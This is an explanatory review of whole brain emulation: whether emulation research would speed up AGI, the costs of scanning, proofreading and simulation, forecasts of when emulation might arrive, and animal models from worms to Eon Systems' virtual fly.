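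Byrnes's case depends on distinguishing two parts of the brain. He thinks the cortex runs one large and fairly uniform learning algorithm, and he would prefer that nobody copy it into a machine. The brain's innate drives come from what he calls the Steering Subsystem, which consists of a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, including some in the hypothalamus. One group might track loneliness. Byrnes reasons that if people can be kind, a machine with sufficiently similar drives could be kind too. To build one, its designers would need to know how the brain produces those drives.

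Neuroscientists characterise about ten of these groups a year, and at that rate the whole set would take centuries. A complete wiring diagram would show researchers which groups to study first, though it would not explain compassion by itself.

Byrnes expects the same diagram to be much less useful for copying the cortex. Scientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex and mapped a piece of it in detail, so a full map would probably add little. A map also records the cortex at only one moment. In principle, it might show what an animal knows, but it would not show how the animal works out something new, which is the ability AI developers most want.

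He also argues that developers have little incentive to learn how to give an AI good drives, because they can build a very capable one without knowing how. They mostly ignore the problem, so someone else has to work on it deliberately. By contrast, a safety researcher who publishes a discovery that is also necessary for building AGI only speeds up AGI, because others would have had to make that discovery before AGI arrived anyway.

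The essay's author is unconvinced, because a published connectome would make it significantly easier to build a partial emulation, and a map of a whole human brain would include the cortex. The author also distrusts this kind of argument. Many people have justified work that speeds up AI by claiming a larger benefit for safety, and funders have often been unable to tell which of them were right.

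This reflects a disagreement about strategy. The essay mainly argues for delaying AGI through treaties, professional norms and social stigma, so even a small acceleration counts as a harm. Byrnes doubts that anyone can delay AGI indefinitely, because that would mean shutting down basic AI-related research everywhere on Earth. If AGI will arrive eventually, someone has to solve alignment first. He thinks that work takes decades and should begin now, and imagines a bare-bones human connectome in 2040 or 2050.

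Byrnes's argument is stronger for current maps. It would weaken if neuroscientists could work out a neuron's behaviour from its structure, which Zanichelli and colleagues recommend attempting in small animals. A map of the cortex would then be much more useful to AI developers, because they could use it to reconstruct some of what the cortex does.

### Eth on probes that favour emulation

Eth shares Bostrom's fear of neuromorphic AI but draws the opposite conclusion about research. He wants to fund nanoscale neural probes, the technology emulation needs most, so that emulation arrives before neuromorphic AI. These probes, which nobody has built yet, would be particles or tiny robots inside a living brain that could monitor every neuron in a large circuit at once and detect many different chemical signals. Neuromorphic AI can be built with a less detailed picture of the brain, so better probes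 should improve emulation's chances of arriving first.

In terms of the earlier sum, he is looking for research that shifts more probability to emulation than to neuromorphic AI. But emulation needs data from an entire brain, whereas a neuromorphic project might need only enough to understand one good circuit. The first working probes would presumably cover a small patch of tissue. They would also show neurons changing during learning, the information that the essay's author most wants to keep from AI developers. Probes could therefore benefit neuromorphic AI first, even if emulation requires them.

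Readers gave different reasons to doubt that emulation needs the probes. One suggested attaching an artificial extension to a person's cortex and letting it gradually take over as the biological brain aged. This would require a good general model of the cortex, but no detailed scan. Eth answered that without a very detailed understanding of the brain, the result might be intelligent but would not behave like the original person, and would be closer to neuromorphic AI than to emulation. Another reader observed that biologists rarely use nanotechnology to study small things, because microscopes and chemical tests are usually enough.

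### How much faster AI would arrive

The arguments so far concern the direction of emulation research's effect, not its size. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the sceptical memo from 2026, estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by about a day.

The calculation, in an appendix largely written by Anthropic's AI system Claude, multiplies the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience by the ratio of the investment to annual spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. The memo puts that spending at $1–2 billion a year.

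| Estimate | Share of AI progress due to neuroscience | $100 million as a share of relevant annual spending | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 5% | 0.2 days |
| Central | 3% | 7% | 0.8 days |
| High | 10% | 10% | 4 days |

In the central case, 3% of 7% is 0.21%, and 0.21% of a year is about 0.8 days.

The 3% comes partly from a list of twenty important ideas in deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Only two of them drew directly on neuroscience: the original idea of a neural network, from 1958, and the convolutional networks of 1989, which AI researchers long used to recognise images. Five more have a weak connection to it, and the other thirteen, including the transformer, have none. The memo gives zero as the most likely future contribution, and its average is 3% only because it allows for surprises.

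The 10% in the high case allows for a surprise insight from neuroscience. If there is a 20% chance each decade that neuroscience supplies a missing insight that speeds AI up by five years, the average gain is one year per decade, or 10%.

An average of about one day could still be alarming, because it could reflect a 1 in 2,000 chance of bringing AGI forward by five years, which is closer to the essay's concern. The essay also argues that little has passed from neuroscience to AI because neuroscientists have understood so little about how brains compute, and that researchers who came close to uploading someone would by then understand a great deal.

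The memo and the essay could both be right, because the memo's figure is for a modest investment in an immature science, while the essay is about a programme big enough to have a chance of success. If the acceleration grew in proportion to the money, a $10 billion programme would bring AGI forward by about eighty days. We have no strong reason to expect this, though, because the last stages of an emulation programme would reveal much more about learning than the first. The memo is more relevant to a funder considering a few million dollars for better microscopes.

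### Flourish

Flourish, a company founded in 2025 by the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon and the former Amazon executive Rob Williams, is trying to find the brain's "core algorithm" and build AI with it. Critics fear that emulation researchers would do this by accident. Deutscher (2026), in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, reports that investors valued the company at $2.5 billion in June 2026 and that about a fifth of the new funding came from Bezos. Flourish is equipping its laboratory with electron microscopes and plans to study cortical columns, small structures that may be a basic unit of computation in the brain.

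It hopes to build systems that use much less power than today's language models and keep learning after release. Citing Wired, bb.lv's *Владелец 219-миллиардного состояния Безос создает искусственный мозг* (2026) reports that Reardon wants a synthetic brain that runs on 50 watts or less. One early product would be a memory system modelled on the hippocampus, a brain region important for forming memories, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим*.

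Flourish had no working system to show at its launch. According to bb.lv, the company admitted this and promised several models soon. It does not appear to have announced any results since. The closest thing to evidence in the launch coverage is a claim, repeated by RBC-Ukraine, that research on the fruit fly found its neural network ten times as efficient as a transformer. That is hard to interpret without knowing what task the two were compared on. The funding is weak evidence too, because one of the main investors is Lux Capital, where Reardon is a venture partner, according to Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026).

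Flourish does show that there would be demand for partial results. The essay cites it for this reason, along with Astera Neuro, which has a similar plan and similar funding. Flourish wants AI that learns continuously, which a frozen emulation can't do, so it is looking for much the same knowledge of the brain's update rules as an emulation project would need. If emulation researchers found a cheaper way to map cortex, a company already buying electron microscopes would have good reason to adopt it.

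But Flourish is looking for the algorithm, not trying to upload anyone, and it would keep looking even if every emulation project closed. Its $500 million is more than ten times the memo's estimate of annual worldwide spending on emulation. Closing a small emulation laboratory might therefore make little difference to when AI developers learn how the brain works, unless that laboratory was about to find something Flourish could not.

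Deutscher reports that the company expects a breakthrough within five years. If the company produces a model that learns continuously because of something its neuroscientists found in brain tissue, the essay's central prediction will look much stronger, and the memo's 3% will look much too low. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the essay's author could still explain it, like the past, by saying that neuroscience had not yet got far enough.

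## The case that emulation would come too late and cost too much to matter

Supporters and opponents of emulation research both assume that emulation could change how advanced AI turns out. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* is the most detailed argument that it won't. The memo predicts that AGI will arrive before any upload, and that AI will do almost any kind of work more cheaply than an upload could.

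The author wrote the memo with Claude Opus 4.6 and posted it on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers often publish. In a note at the top, the author says the ideas are their own. The appendices are mostly Claude's work and less polished. They contain much of the arithmetic, which is therefore worth checking.

### Scanning a human brain

According to the memo, twenty electron microscopes took about four years to scan a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres, or 80 microscope-years of work. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so scanning one would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years. The author puts the cost at around $100 billion. A suitable microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, plus about as much again for maintenance over three to five years. At those prices the total could be anything from about $40 billion to more than $1 trillion, which puts the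 author's estimate near the bottom of the range.

Expansion microscopy is slower today but has more room to improve. LICONN, the most advanced version for mapping every neuron in a piece of tissue, imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours. At that rate, a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. Another kind of light microscope already images tissue 56 times faster, but too coarsely to trace every neuron. If engineers can combine its speed with LICONN's way of preparing tissue, scanning a brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years. At $250,000 a microscope, a laboratory could then buy 16,000 for $4 billion and finish in a year, or 4,000 for $1 billion and finish in four years.

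The appendix on laboratory work contains two errors. It allows six and a half hours to image each cubic millimetre of brain, but LICONN took that long to image a thousandth of that volume. Even at the faster rate, a cubic millimetre would take a microscope about five days. The appendix also gives the width of a one-millimetre block, swollen sixteenfold, as 16 centimetres instead of 16 millimetres. The gel being processed at any moment would therefore fill a few buckets, not the 25 to 30 cubic metres given in the appendix. Neither error changes the number of microscopes.

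More importantly, the memo describes the mouse scan as finished but also says that no mouse connectome exists. Both could be true if nobody has yet traced the neurons through the images. But the work under way is much more modest. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) describes projects aimed at a whole mouse brain as recently launched. Google Research is mapping a small part of a mouse brain to find out whether mapping the whole is feasible, and a programme of the US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about a thirtieth of one by 2028, as Schons reports. The figure of 80 microscope-years looks like a projection put in the past tense by mistake. It is almost exactly the time needed to scan 500 cubic millimetres at the memo's top imaging speed, 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second.

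In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, made a similar projection. According to Schons, it estimated that imaging a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. So the memo's figure is reasonable, though nobody seems to have done the scan.

Wellcome expected the next stage to cost far more, because paying people to correct the tracing software's mistakes would add $7–21 billion and stretch the project to as long as 17 years. Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* estimates the labour at around 100,000 person-years. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit trying to automate this work, attributes more than 95% of the total cost to proofreading. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* gives the Wellcome projection as about 15 years and $10 billion, within those ranges.

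Schons thinks these figures are already out of date. PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google Research, reduces proofreading about eightyfold, which would cut $7–21 billion to roughly $90–260 million. Given this and other advances, he now expects a mouse connectome to take about five years and cost about $100 million, although elsewhere in the article he estimates the first at low hundreds of millions.

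The same eightyfold saving would not be enough for a human brain. At the rate experts managed on a cubic millimetre of human cortex, proofreading a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, and the saving would only reduce that to almost two million person-years. Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at current prices, at least 25 times the memo's allowance for microscopes. The memo's view of scanning may therefore be too optimistic, which would strengthen its conclusion.

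### Learning how neurons change

A scan would produce only a frozen emulation unless researchers also knew the brain's update rules. The memo describes two practical ways to find them. The first is to grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them, preserve them at a chosen moment and measure the molecules inside. Each measurement would cost roughly $30–100 at scale. A million would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, more than the scan itself. Nobody knows how many are necessary. Each batch of neurons also takes one to three months to mature, however much money is available.

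The second way is to simulate the molecules. In the best available example, a supercomputer node took about ten days to simulate ten seconds of activity at a single dendritic spine, one of the tiny bumps on a neuron where synapses form, and the simulation followed only one chain of chemical signals. A useful virtual measurement would have to cover minutes or hours and many more chemicals, and would cost $20,000 to $2 million on today's hardware. Better algorithms could greatly reduce this cost, and the author expects advanced AI to find some.

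### Why memory sets the number of chips

To estimate the cost of running an upload, the memo's author starts from a fairly realistic brain model described by Zanichelli and colleagues. The model recalculates every neuron and synapse 10,000 times a second, which takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations a second. The H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, can do about 67 trillion operations a second on this kind of problem, so the model would need about 209,000 of them.

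Most of that arithmetic is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average, so a synapse has nearly always received no new signal since it was last recalculated. Updating each synapse only when a signal reaches it cuts the work per synapse from 80,000 operations a second to about 100. With this change and lower numerical precision, about 5,000 chips could do all the arithmetic, including modelling how synapses learn.

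But the machine must still store every synapse, including the silent ones. For each synapse, it must record which neurons it connects, how strong it is and how far along it is in any process of change. At 32 bytes for each of 170 trillion synapses, that comes to about five petabytes. Storing some of the numbers less precisely reduces the total to 3.5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding 3.5 petabytes would take more than 40,000 chips, and most of their arithmetic capacity would sit idle.

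The memo gives three cases, each at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour:

| Case | Memory needed | Chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every synapse | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Delete some of the weakest | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Delete most of the weakest | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 |

The middle row is the memo's central estimate. It depends on deleting weak synapses, a technique that, according to the appendix, nobody has validated for realistic brain models. Nobody knows whether a person's memories would survive it. The cautious figure is therefore 40,000 chips, or about 56,000 if the variables involved in learning have to stay at full precision. But a chip with twice the memory would halve the count, even if it were no faster.

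### How fast an upload could think, and at what price

The memo's top speed is about five times human speed because the chips must stay synchronized. The model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and every chip must finish one step before any can begin the next. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds. Each of the 20,000 chips handles 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to do their arithmetic, which leaves about nine for exchanging signals. At ten times human speed, a step would last only ten microseconds, which isn't enough for the arithmetic alone.

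Extra chips would speed up the arithmetic, so an owner who paid for them could run an emulation somewhat faster than five times human speed. A stricter limit appears near a hundred times human speed, where each step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a signal takes to cross the network and return. Salamon's thousandfold speed-up therefore looks impossible on this kind of machine.

Even five times real speed is far beyond anything yet achieved. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 chips, and the model ran at 1/120 of real speed. The simulated neurons were simple and had only a tenth to a fifth as many synapses as real ones. According to Schons, the chips spent much of their time waiting for signals from one another. The memo's upload would have to run 600 times faster than the Fudan simulation, with a more complicated model.

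If an upload costs $40,000 an hour to run and works at one to five times human speed, the equivalent of an hour of human work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. Forty people answered the Metaculus forecasting question *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated*, and their median forecast was about $13,500 for an hour of the first upload's experience. That is in line with the memo, but the middle half of the forecasts ran from about $400 to $684,000, so the agreement is weak evidence.

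The comparison with AI is worse for uploads. The 20,000 chips needed for one upload could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at once. An AI can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an upload would spend several hours on it at $40,000 an hour. This assumes that both would do the job equally well. The author accepts that a few tasks might specifically need a human mind, and argues that uploads will have to justify their cost on those tasks.

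### Distilled uploads

One reply is that nobody would run the full model for long, because engineers could distil it by training a smaller neural network to reproduce what the emulation does. The memo cites Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second might be enough for the brain's cognitive work. If so, about 15 H100s could run a distilled upload for $30 an hour, making it cheaper than the professional.

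That estimate covers only arithmetic, which is no longer the constraint. Fifteen H100s have 1.2 terabytes of memory, so distillation would also have to shrink the upload's memory requirements more than a thousandfold without losing the person.

The memo offers the guess that engineers could distil the next few seconds of behaviour quite cheaply, but expresses much less confidence about distilling how a person's beliefs and memories develop over years. To learn that, the smaller network might have to train on years of the full emulation's life. At five times human speed, a run covering ten years would take two years and cost about $700 million. It would also put a person through ten years of experience to produce training data.

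Distillation may also remove what made the upload attractive. If the network learned only from outward behaviour, it would be an imitation, like the language model trained on a diary. Training on activity inside the emulated brain might preserve more. Either way, engineers need a working emulation before they can distil it, so distillation can make uploads cheaper without bringing the first one sooner.

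### When a human emulation might arrive

The most useful dates for emulation come from three sources. Schons estimates when the first human emulation will arrive, and calls his estimate optimistic. Sandberg calculated a probability for each year in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014). Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?* (2025). For AGI, Sarma and colleagues reviewed forecasts available in early 2026.

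| Source | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Schons | Human emulation | Late 2040s |
| Sandberg | Human emulation, if it ever arrives | Median 2064 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | Human emulation | Median around 2125 |
| Sarma and colleagues, on some credible forecasters, including AI company leaders | AGI | 2027–2030 |
| Sarma and colleagues, on prediction markets and models based on computing power | AGI | 2030s |
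| Sarma and colleagues, on a 2023 survey of AI researchers | Machines better than humans at every task | Median 2047 |

The two sets of dates overlap only if the slowest AGI forecast and the fastest emulation forecast are both right. Schons's date also assumes that somebody first emulates a small animal convincingly, and he allows that human emulation could be delayed by 20 to 50 years. He expects the first human emulations to be generic, built from many people's data, so uploading a specific person would come later. The memo broadly accepts his estimates and forecasts AGI within 20 years, probably within five to ten.

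The neuroscientists' date of 2125 deserves some caution, because fewer than one in ten of those invited replied, and many who study memory have no special knowledge of computing. They expected animal emulations sooner, with median dates of 2045 for a worm and 2065 for a mouse.

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median participant gave a brain simulation a 15% chance of being the first such system, against 50% for AI based on machine learning, and 89% thought it unlikely that any such system would arrive before AGI. The sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people who work on preserving human bodies for future revival. On average they gave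 emulation a 62% chance of ever being able to revive people preserved by 2025, and 14 of them expected it to become available before other revival methods. Their careers depend on some such method working, but even their optimistic forecasts are compatible with emulation arriving long after AGI.

### Where the year 2064 comes from

Writers often quote 2064 as the expected date for emulation. A question-and-answer page called *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* presents it as Sandberg's prediction, while an online summary of Sandberg's paper describes only a "significant chance" of emulation before then. The date is the median of 100,000 scenarios that Sandberg generated by computer.

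For each scenario, the program randomly picked how much detail an emulation needs, how much a project could spend on computing (from $1 million to $1 billion) and when in the following 30 years serious work on scanning would begin. It also drew times for scanning to succeed and for neuroscientists to learn how to turn a scan into a working model. Emulation arrived once the hardware, scanning and neuroscience were all ready. Among the scenarios where it arrived at all, half had it before 2064, a quarter before 2053, a quarter after 2080, and only 2.4% before 2040.

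Sandberg chose the probabilities himself and called them "the author's own guesses". An earlier version, using different data on the price of computing, gave 2059. So 2064 is one informed person's carefully worked-out opinion from 2014, not the result of a survey of experts. The similar date in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014), 2063, is the end of the fifty years that the paper examines, not a forecast.

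Sandberg's model exposes a weakness in the memo, which uses 2026 prices for a technology that its author doesn't expect for decades. In 56% of his scenarios, computing power is the last requirement to be met, and the first upload costs between $1 million and $1 billion. In most of the others, neuroscience is last. Computers have had years to get cheaper by then, and a million dollars might buy hundreds of uploads, or in extreme cases billions. If chips became 200 times cheaper, an upload would cost no more than the $200-an-hour professional. It would still struggle to compete with AI running on the same chips.

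### Whether more money would help

These dates assume that emulation stays a small field. The memo puts current spending on it in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. AI receives hundreds of billions. According to the memo, spending on that scale would speed up emulation considerably but is unlikely to come before AGI.

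The falling price of a mouse connectome is the best evidence that emulation could arrive earlier than projected. Wellcome's estimate was several billion dollars, but within about three years the estimate had fallen to a few hundred million or less, mostly because of one piece of software and better ways of preparing tissue. That progress was in mapping, though, and it isn't clear that funding would bring as much progress in recording every neuron in a living mammal's brain. Schons proposes spending about $100 million on emulating a fly or a young fish first, which would at least show what data is needed to emulate a larger brain.

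### If AGI helps to build uploads

AI could also do much of the research. Some of Caviola and Saad's participants expected AI to speed up emulation, and the memo's author thinks a superintelligent AI would make proofreading almost free and design far better experiments. Schons is more doubtful because the work involves dozens of interdependent steps, and chemistry and physics determine how long many of them take.

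The memo estimates that the remaining steps would take at least six months, even with a superintelligent AI in charge. Neurons have to grow before anyone can study them, tissue needs weeks of chemical preparation, and a careful team would emulate a mouse before destroying a human brain. The six-month estimate assumes that everything works the first time and that someone spends about $10 billion on equipment. A more realistic estimate is over a year, or longer if the team also emulates monkeys.

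This is a much weaker version of "too late". If superintelligent AI can produce an upload in a year or two, uploads would arrive too late for the important decisions only if those were made very quickly. If governments and companies spend five years deciding how much control to hand over to AI, uploads could be available for part of that time. The argument against them would then depend on their cost and on whether people had good reason to trust them more than AI.

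### A halt to AI development

The memo's best case for uploads depends on a global halt that would begin around the time of AGI. Existing AI systems would help build uploads during the halt, and the uploads would help make the next step safe. Money spent on emulation today would be useful if it got uploads ready before the halt collapsed.

Let h be the chance of collapse in each month, T the number of months it takes to build uploads, and Δ the number of months that earlier spending saves. If Δ is small, the extra chance of finishing in time is approximately

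V = hΔ × e^(−hT)

Here e^(−hT) is the chance that the halt lasts about as long as the work takes, and hΔ is the chance that it collapses during the few months saved. If the halt is very stable, uploads will arrive in time even without those months, and if it is very fragile, they will be late even with them, so V is small in both cases. V is largest when h = 1/T, which makes the expected length of the halt equal to the length of the work. Its value is then Δ/(eT), where e is about 2.718.

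The author sets T at 12 months and estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would save 0.3 months. In the best case, V is then 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%. Since the timing is unlikely to be that good, the author uses 0.3%. The author multiplies this by a 1% chance that the world agrees on a halt and uploads prove useful, and by the ten percentage points by which having them in time might reduce the risk of existential catastrophe. The result is a reduction in risk of about three in a million. The author thinks spending $10 million might still be worthwhile, but spending $1 billion would not be.

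The 0.3 months is the least certain number in the calculation. The author supposes that if AGI is ten years away, the field will spend $600 million by then and save two months in total, and that $100 million accounts for about 15% of that saving. The saving is small because AI would redo most of the research anyway. If $100 million saved three months instead, the best case would rise to about 9%.

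The formula also gives a different result if the halt begins before AGI, as people who want a long ban on AI hope it will. No superintelligent AI would then be available to finish the work in a year, so T would be measured in decades, but human research would no longer become obsolete. The benefit would depend on the fraction of the time that money can save. Shortening a 25-year programme by five years would raise the chance of finishing in time by at most 7 or 8 percentage points, many times the memo's figure. The programme's findings could also leak during the remaining 20 years.

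## How far brain emulation has got in animals

Forecasts of human brain emulation rest on work done mostly on worms, young fish and flies. Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed this work in September 2025 and concluded that the field lacks data more than computing power. An ordinary computer can run a model of a worm's nervous system, and a single graphics chip can run a model of a fly's. But modellers have few measurements of neural activity in these animals, and hardly any come with a map of the same animal's wiring.

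| Animal | Neurons | Share recorded at once, neuron by neuron | Wiring diagram, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About half | Complete, for several worms |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | About 80% | Whole brain scanned, corrections under way |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Upper third of the brain | Complete, for both sexes |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 1% | About 0.2% of the brain, mostly uncorrected |
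| Human | 86 billion | Tiny samples from patients | Less than 0.0001% of the brain |

The reviewers call a recording or a model "whole-brain" only if it covers at least 90% of the neurons, and no recording does yet. Most recordings are also slow. The usual optical method tracks calcium, which rises when a neuron is active, and typically takes one to thirty readings a second. Sessions last minutes or hours, usually with the animal's head held still.

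### The worm

Biologists published a wiring diagram of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, in 1986, after 15 years of work that included tracing neurons by hand on printed micrographs. Nobody has emulated the worm from it. A 2023 experiment by Randi and colleagues, described by Zanichelli and colleagues, shows one reason. The team activated neurons with light and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. The signals often didn't go where the diagram predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act beyond the synapse. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, one class of these chemicals, and no simulation includes them.

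Two worms of the same age and sex can differ in up to half of their synaptic connections. Modellers routinely combine the wiring of one animal with recordings from others, and nobody knows how much this matters.

OpenWorm, an open project that began in 2011, built a simulated worm that could crawl. Its neurons sent commands to its muscles but got no feedback from the body, so the worm couldn't react to its surroundings. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, added that feedback. Its simulated worm senses a chemical in the water and zigzags towards it, as real worms do when they look for food.

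BAAIWorm is unusually detailed. It includes 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, each divided into segments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long, with 14 types of ion channel. The simulated body has 96 muscles and moves in real time. But the modellers could check only five of the neurons against electrical recordings, and assigned values to the others by grouping them with similar cells. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled calcium recordings from real worms. The resemblance is close, but it is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would be, because the modellers tuned the network to produce it.

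Removing the synapses from the model disrupts its forward movement, so the wiring contributes. However, the model performs only one behaviour. Real worms also sleep, search for lost food in a set pattern, and learn to avoid smells they associate with harm.

In 2024, Simeon and colleagues ignored the biology and trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what a worm's neurons would do next. The best networks predicted 20 to 30 steps of about 0.7 seconds each. The team extrapolated from how accuracy improved with more data and estimated that predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even a network trained on that much data would imitate the worm rather than emulate it.

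### The zebrafish larva

A young zebrafish is transparent, so researchers can watch nearly all of its brain through a microscope. Like us, it is a vertebrate whose neurons communicate mainly by spikes, whereas only a few of the worm's neurons are thought to spike.

The best recording is ZAPBench, a public dataset. It covers more than 70,000 neurons in one fish over about two hours, at roughly one reading a second, while the fish responded to flashes and moving patterns. Researchers trained an AI model on most of the recording and tested it on the rest, including a type of task they had left out of the training. On that task, the model predicted the next reading better than later ones. The model had no body and received no information about what the fish was seeing. Training it on two other fish first didn't help.

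Other models cover small parts of the brain. Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons in the brainstem that help to hold the eyes steady, and built a simple model from the connections. The model's predictions of how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position matched recordings from 20 other fish. Liu and colleagues modelled the reflex that makes a fish swim against a current when its surroundings seem to drift past. They put their model in a robot, which held its position in moving water using only its cameras. Each node in that model represents the average activity of a population of similar neurons, so the model is far from an emulation.

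ZAPBench is most promising because researchers also scanned the brain of the same fish. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected its connectome within about a year. Researchers could then build a model brain from one animal's wiring and compare it with that animal's recorded neural activity, which nobody has been able to do for a whole vertebrate brain.

### The fruit fly

The fruit fly has the best wiring diagram of any animal with a complex brain. The FlyWire project reconstructed the brain of one female fly, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Proofreading took 33 person-years. Published neuron counts vary because modellers used different versions of the reconstruction. According to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, an earlier version had 127,978 neurons, and most of the neurons missing from it were light detectors.

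Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned that earlier version into a working model, using almost nothing except the wiring and a prediction of whether each neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours. Every neuron follows the same two equations:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the input it has recently received. Without input, the voltage drifts back to rest over about T = 20 milliseconds, and the input fades over about τ = 5 milliseconds. When a neighbour fires, g rises or falls by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two cells. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. With these values, a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire, so most neurons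 need several inputs in quick succession.

The 0.275 millivolts is the model's only adjustable number. The team chose it so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors would strongly activate a motor neuron called MN9, which helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. Everything else came from the wiring or earlier measurements.

To see whether the wiring mattered, the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the real strengths, but in only 1 out of 100 with shuffled ones.

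The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons labelled Ir94e would suppress feeding, except when the sugar was very strong. Biologists had thought that these neurons attracted flies to food, but when the team switched them on in live flies, the results matched the model's prediction.

The model's errors also show its limits. Its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. This is probably why the model missed a cell type called Phantom, which seems to trigger feeding by shutting off another inhibitory cell. It also missed Usnea, a cell type that appears to depend on neuropeptides. As with the worm, a model built from the wiring alone leaves out the chemistry that acts beyond the synapse. This model also doesn't simulate hunger, gap junctions (direct electrical links between neurons) or learning.

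### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that hopes to emulate human brains, released a video of a virtual fly walking towards slices of banana, stopping to clean dust off itself, and eating. Dots representing a fly's brain flickered beside it. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote that they had "uploaded a fruit fly".

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a much more modest system. It works in steps of 15 milliseconds:

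1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, and the software activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. Activity spreads through the model's roughly 140,000 neurons.
3. The software reads a few descending neurons, which in a real fly carry commands from the brain towards the body. Two of them control turning, for example, and another controls forward speed.
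4. Controllers in the virtual body turn these signals into movements, which change what the fly senses next.

Nearly all the parts already existed. The brain is the 2024 model by Shiu, who now works at Eon. The body is NeuroMechFly, an 87-joint model that other researchers had built from X-ray scans of a real fly. The visual system comes from a 2024 model by Lappalainen and colleagues, which the NeuroMechFly team had already connected to the body. Eon's contribution was to connect a model of the fly's whole central brain to a simulated body, so that each affected the other.

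When The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported on the project, Eon Systems had put the code for the brain model online, but not the code connecting it to the body. Outsiders would most need to see the connecting code, because Eon acknowledges choosing by hand how strongly each descending neuron affects the body. Eon also describes the visual activity in its video as somewhat "decorative", because this activity barely influences what the fly does.

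The brain model sends something like "go forward" or "turn left" to controllers that engineers trained to imitate real flies, and these controllers move the legs. In a living fly, thousands of neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, control the legs, and Eon's model includes none of them. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a detailed critique, points out that the video would look much the same if the brain model were replaced by a short script that made the body groom when dusty, feed when it touched sugar and otherwise walk.

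Brunton, Abe and colleagues at the University of Washington made a similar point in *The digital sphinx*. They connected a simulation based on the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body, then trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked convincingly, even though the connectome came from an animal without legs.

This doesn't show that Eon's brain model is useless. The worm's brain needed a trained translator, but Eon says it set the connections by hand. (The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning, which Eon's own account doesn't mention.) The brain model also passed the shuffling test in 2024, when it had no body. But Eon's account doesn't include a shuffling test of the whole system. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research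 Campus, told The Transmitter that a random network might also produce a walking fly.

Shiu accepted some of this. He said the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg has argued that uploading comes in degrees. But according to the critique, by this standard Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, and so is any brain model that uses real anatomy.

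### Where the 95% figure comes from

Much of the publicity included an accuracy figure for the 2024 model. Human Progress quotes the claim in The Innermost Loop, the newsletter of Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross, that the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". Futurism reported the figure as a finding of the original research.

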